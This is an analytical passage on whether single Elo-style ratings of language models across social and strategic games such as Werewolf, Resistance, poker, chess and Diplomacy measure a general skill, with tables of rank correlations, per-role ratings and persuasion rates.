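The round-robin that He and colleagues ran comes closest to testing all three claims. Its ten models played 4,588 games under one protocol, in five families:

- normal-form games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose moves simultaneously, usually without talking
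- economic games such as bargaining and card trading
- bluffing games such as Liar's Dice
- hidden-role games such as Werewolf
- social strategy games, in which players form alliances and vote each other out

Eighteen of the 22 games are competitive and count towards the Elo ratings. The other four test cooperation and coordination and have separate win rates.

The order of the models is very stable across random samples of the games. Rankings from two random halves of the games have a rank correlation of 0.97, after a correction for the smaller number of games in each half. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The ranking from a random fifth of the games has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. GPT-5 mini came first and GPT-4o second in every half that He and colleagues checked.

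This pool is easy to rank, though, because its open models range from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It is also weak by current standards. Its top model, GPT-5 mini, came last in both Werewolf and poker at Game Arena.

### Predicting a match

He and colleagues compared predicted and actual win rates, but on the same games that produced the ratings. They sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, and the prediction was within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total score. All of GPT-5 mini's opponents are in the "weaker" group, so the prediction for that group was almost certain to be close.

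Within this pool, the ratings depend little on which opponents a model meets. Refitting a model's rating against only the top, middle or bottom of the field changed it by just 8 points on average. This test included no new opponents, so it doesn't show whether the ratings would hold against them.

The check also averages over 18 games, so it can hide large errors in any one kind of game. The table shows what the published ratings imply for a match between Gemma3-12B, ranked sixth overall, and Qwen3-1.7B, ranked last.

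| Ratings used | Expected score for Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|
| All competitive games | 61% |
| Hidden-role games | 74% |
| Social strategy games | 58% |
| Bluffing games | 46% |
| Economic games | 46% |
| Normal-form games | 38% |

The overall rating understates Gemma's strength in hidden-role games and ranks the two models in the wrong order in three of the five families. Chance could explain the reversals in bluffing and economic games, but probably not the one in normal-form games, where the models' 95% intervals don't overlap.

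### Is there a general skill?

If every family of games measured the same skill, each family's ranking of the agents would match the overall ranking except for noise. He et al. estimate this noise by splitting each family's games in half and comparing the two halves. The square root of the agreement between the halves is roughly the highest correlation one could expect between that family's ranking and the overall ranking.

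| Family | Share of competitive games played | Agreement between halves | Expected if only noise differed | Actual agreement with overall order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 43% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | 6% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Normal-form | 24% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Bluffing | 16% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Economic | 11% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The evidence for a general skill is in the first two rows. The orders from hidden-role and social strategy games agree at 0.88, so a single number seems reasonable for games in which players talk and then vote. Hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive games, which might explain why their order matches the overall order so well. But when He and colleagues gave the five families equal weight, the result still matched the overall order at 0.96.

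That 0.96 is weaker support than it looks, because hidden-role games still count for more in an average of ratings. Their ratings span 282 points from top to bottom, while bluffing ratings span only 128. Averaging the models' ranks in the five families instead lowers agreement with the overall order to about 0.83. An average of the other four families agrees with the hidden-role order at about 0.65, and at only 0.31 without GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o. Much of the apparent general skill therefore comes from these two models, which are better than the rest at most things.

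The reversals in the other families aren't all evidence of separate skills either. In hidden-role games, the median model rates 205 points above a player that moves at random, but in normal-form games it rates only 10 points above one. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can do much better than random play. The models' results in normal-form games are repeatable (agreement between halves was 0.89), but they may reflect consistent habits rather than skill.

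Even where one number works, it may not measure a social skill. The overall rating correlates at 0.83 and 0.89 with two tests of theory of mind, which require inferring what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. It also correlates at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Ten models are too few to tell whether the rating reflects social skill or general ability.

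A general skill should also carry over from one game to another. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5 mini played ten games against itself, wrote a strategy guide and read it before later games. Guides written from the same game raised its rating by 51 points on average across Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance, mostly because of Werewolf. Guides written from the other two games lowered it by 13 points, which is within the margin of error.

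*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for training that rewards a model for winning. The training did not reliably improve play across games, and it helped most in games with more structured feedback. Both results are only weak evidence against a general skill, because a training method can fail to teach a skill that exists.

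### How the weakest model came first in three games

Qwen3-1.7B is last overall but first in three games: Sheriff, Insider and the Minority Game. In each case, the way it won matters.

In Sheriff, merchants may smuggle goods and bribe the Sheriff, the player who decides whether to inspect their bags. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, which worked because 85% of them held contraband. But it also inspected 79% of the other bags, so it was hardly judging which opponents were smuggling. GPT-5 mini inspected only 20% of bribed bags. Taking a bribe earned the Sheriff 3.96 gold on average, compared with 3.16 for an inspection, but it let the smuggler gain about 5 gold relative to the Sheriff, and the richest player wins.

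In Insider, a group guesses a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then tries to identify the Insider, the one member who knew the word from the start. Qwen3-1.7B asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word, which revealed its role. The model then caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5 mini, whose good questions helped the Insider stay hidden. The Minority Game rewards whoever picks the less popular option, and random play is hard to beat.

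Bargaining has the same problem as Sheriff. Two players divide 10 tokens in each of 10 rounds, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. If a player rejects an offer, neither gets any tokens for that round. GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games.

Accepting four tokens out of ten leaves a player four tokens richer but two further behind its opponent. The rating counts only the second effect, so it penalises GPT-5 mini for something a company might want from a negotiator. (Refusing might still pay in tokens if it teaches the opponent to offer more.)

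He and colleagues also combined the five games that involve negotiation into one rating. GPT-5 mini leads with 1107, while the other nine models are between 976 and 1003. With a gap of 27 points, the best of the nine is expected to score only 54% against the worst. The nine may still differ in skill, because a model's strengths and weaknesses in different games can cancel out in the combined rating. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, leads in Sheriff but comes last in the social strategy games, and the rating includes both.

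### Two sides, two ratings

A single rating can also hide differences in a model's skill between roles in the same game. In Resistance, a leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and any Spies on the team can secretly make the mission fail. GPT-5 mini has the highest rating of the ten models on the Resistance side (1296) but ranks near the middle as a Spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranks near the middle as a Spy (1050) but has the lowest Resistance rating (603).

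The two sides are about equally strong when everyone moves at random, so the rules don't explain this. GPT-5 mini's choice of teams helps explain its high Resistance rating. When it led the Resistance, 43% of the teams it proposed contained a Spy, compared with 79% of random teams.

Across the six hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differ by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases, and the median gap is 190. These figures overstate how uneven the models are. Each side's rating rests on 27 games, so the margin of error on a gap is roughly 185 points even when a model wins about as often as it loses. Some of the gaps also come from the rules. In Chameleon, for example, random play gives the minority side a 200-point advantage. Chance is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-3B's gap of 447 points, but many of the smaller gaps may reflect little difference in skill.

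### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena shows similar reversals among stronger models. The table lists the eight models that played all three games, ordered by Werewolf rating. Poker results are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands.

| Model, in Werewolf order | Chess Elo | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5 |
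| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads the other two games but loses at poker. Bad luck can't explain the losses, since it played 180,000 hands and its 95% interval runs from −19 to −11. When it was in the big blind, it folded to 44% of opening raises, while GPT-5.2 folded to 8%.

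The models' Werewolf ranking has a rank correlation of 0.62 with their chess ranking and 0.21 with their poker ranking. The chess and poker rankings are almost unrelated, at 0.02. With only eight models, even the 0.62 could be due to chance. Poker involves no talking, so this result is stronger evidence against a general strategic skill than against a general social one.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is not consistent across games. They still plan a combined rating but want to avoid a "single opaque score". Their results show how much such a rating would depend on which games it includes. Averaging the eight models' ranks in the three games above puts GPT-5.2 first, although it leads only at poker. Adding Game Arena's second chess event, which starts from set openings, produces a tie between GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models.

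*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) combines ten games in a Bradley–Terry fit that balances them so that a game with many quick matches can't dominate. But someone still has to decide whether two kinds of chess count as one game or two.

### How much of Cicero's success came from talking

Cicero's success in the online Diplomacy league could reflect good planning, good persuasion or both. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two.

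In a first experiment of 180 games, Cicero played all seven powers. Three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best kind of message added 0.2 more than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. But copies of the same planning program may anticipate each other without talking, so this is weak evidence about games against people.

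In a further 24 games, two to four people played in each and Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Supply centres are a fairer comparison. Counting each power equally, Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 centres and people with 3.3.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned orders before the talks began. An attempt to persuade succeeded if the other player replaced a planned order with the suggested move. People and Cicero made such attempts in about 8% of their messages.

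| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero outplayed people at Diplomacy while persuading them about half as often as they persuaded each other. Its results are good evidence of skill at the game, but they don't show that it is a skilled negotiator.

The persuasion figures have weaknesses too. The software that detected persuasion missed more than a quarter of cases, and about a fifth of its detections were wrong. People also knew that a program was playing, and many worked out which players were Cicero. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke its word less often than people did, according to the software. Some of its difficulty in persuading people may have come from their distrust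 of a program rather than from poor arguments.

Werewolf can depend much more on talking than Diplomacy does. When He and colleagues replayed the same deals without the daytime discussion, GPT-5 mini's village won 30% of its games instead of 96%. It won 22% when each player had a turn of private reasoning in place of the discussion. The gap between the highest and lowest Werewolf ratings also shrank from 725 points to 232. A Werewolf rating in this pool therefore largely measures how well models use conversation, whereas much of Cicero's Diplomacy score seems to come from planning.

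### Alternatives to a single number

The simplest improvement is to rate each role or side separately. A developer could then see that GPT-5 mini needs to improve as a Spy, which its overall rating can't show. Separate ratings require more games, and they are meaningful only relative to the other side's ratings. GPT-5 mini's Werewolves won 89% of games against other models' villages but 37% against its own, because its village was much harder to fool.

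Rating each skill separately can give more detail than one overall rating, but how much depends on how the ratings are built. One research team tags each game with the skills it seems to need, then computes a rating for each skill from all the games with that tag. The team's deception rating puts 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall rating, so it adds little. Six of the ten games used for the deception rating are the hidden-role games, where a model spends half its time on the side that detects lies instead of telling them.

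Measuring what players do is more informative than a single number. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, measures lying and lie detection separately in Werewolf. In 100 games, the Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and the other players judged statements correctly only about 52% of the time. However, the speakers rated their own honesty, so some of these ratings may be wrong.

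*QUACK* (2026) checks players' claims against what happened in a game where a crew of Geese hunts for impostor Ducks. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as the Geese, but 16.4% of its claims about locations were false. A developer would want to know about these false claims, which the win rate doesn't show.

Such measures are better for explaining the result than for replacing it, because a player can score well on one of them and still lose. Proxy measures may also barely distinguish between players, as happened with Game Arena's Werewolf models.

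A single number is still useful for tracking progress, such as whether a new version of a model beats the old one in the same setting. Whoever publishes it should also publish the pool, the rules (including how a finished game becomes a score) and the residual error, which is how far off the predictions are for games left out of the fit. With these details, readers would have known about the errors that ended so many Secret Mafia games, and that the Codenames rankings, according to *MINDGAMES*, mix strategic ability with following the rules.

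Evaluators should report the error separately for each role and type of game, since an overall average would hide cases like Gemma3-12B against Qwen3-1.7B. Testing whether ratings predict results better than roles alone also takes many games. If ratings predict 60% of results correctly, roles alone predict 57%, and the two forecasts disagree on about 30% of games, it takes about 1,300 unseen games to show that the difference isn't chance. He et al. have 270 games of Werewolf. Game Arena's public records contain more than enough games, so anyone could run the test.
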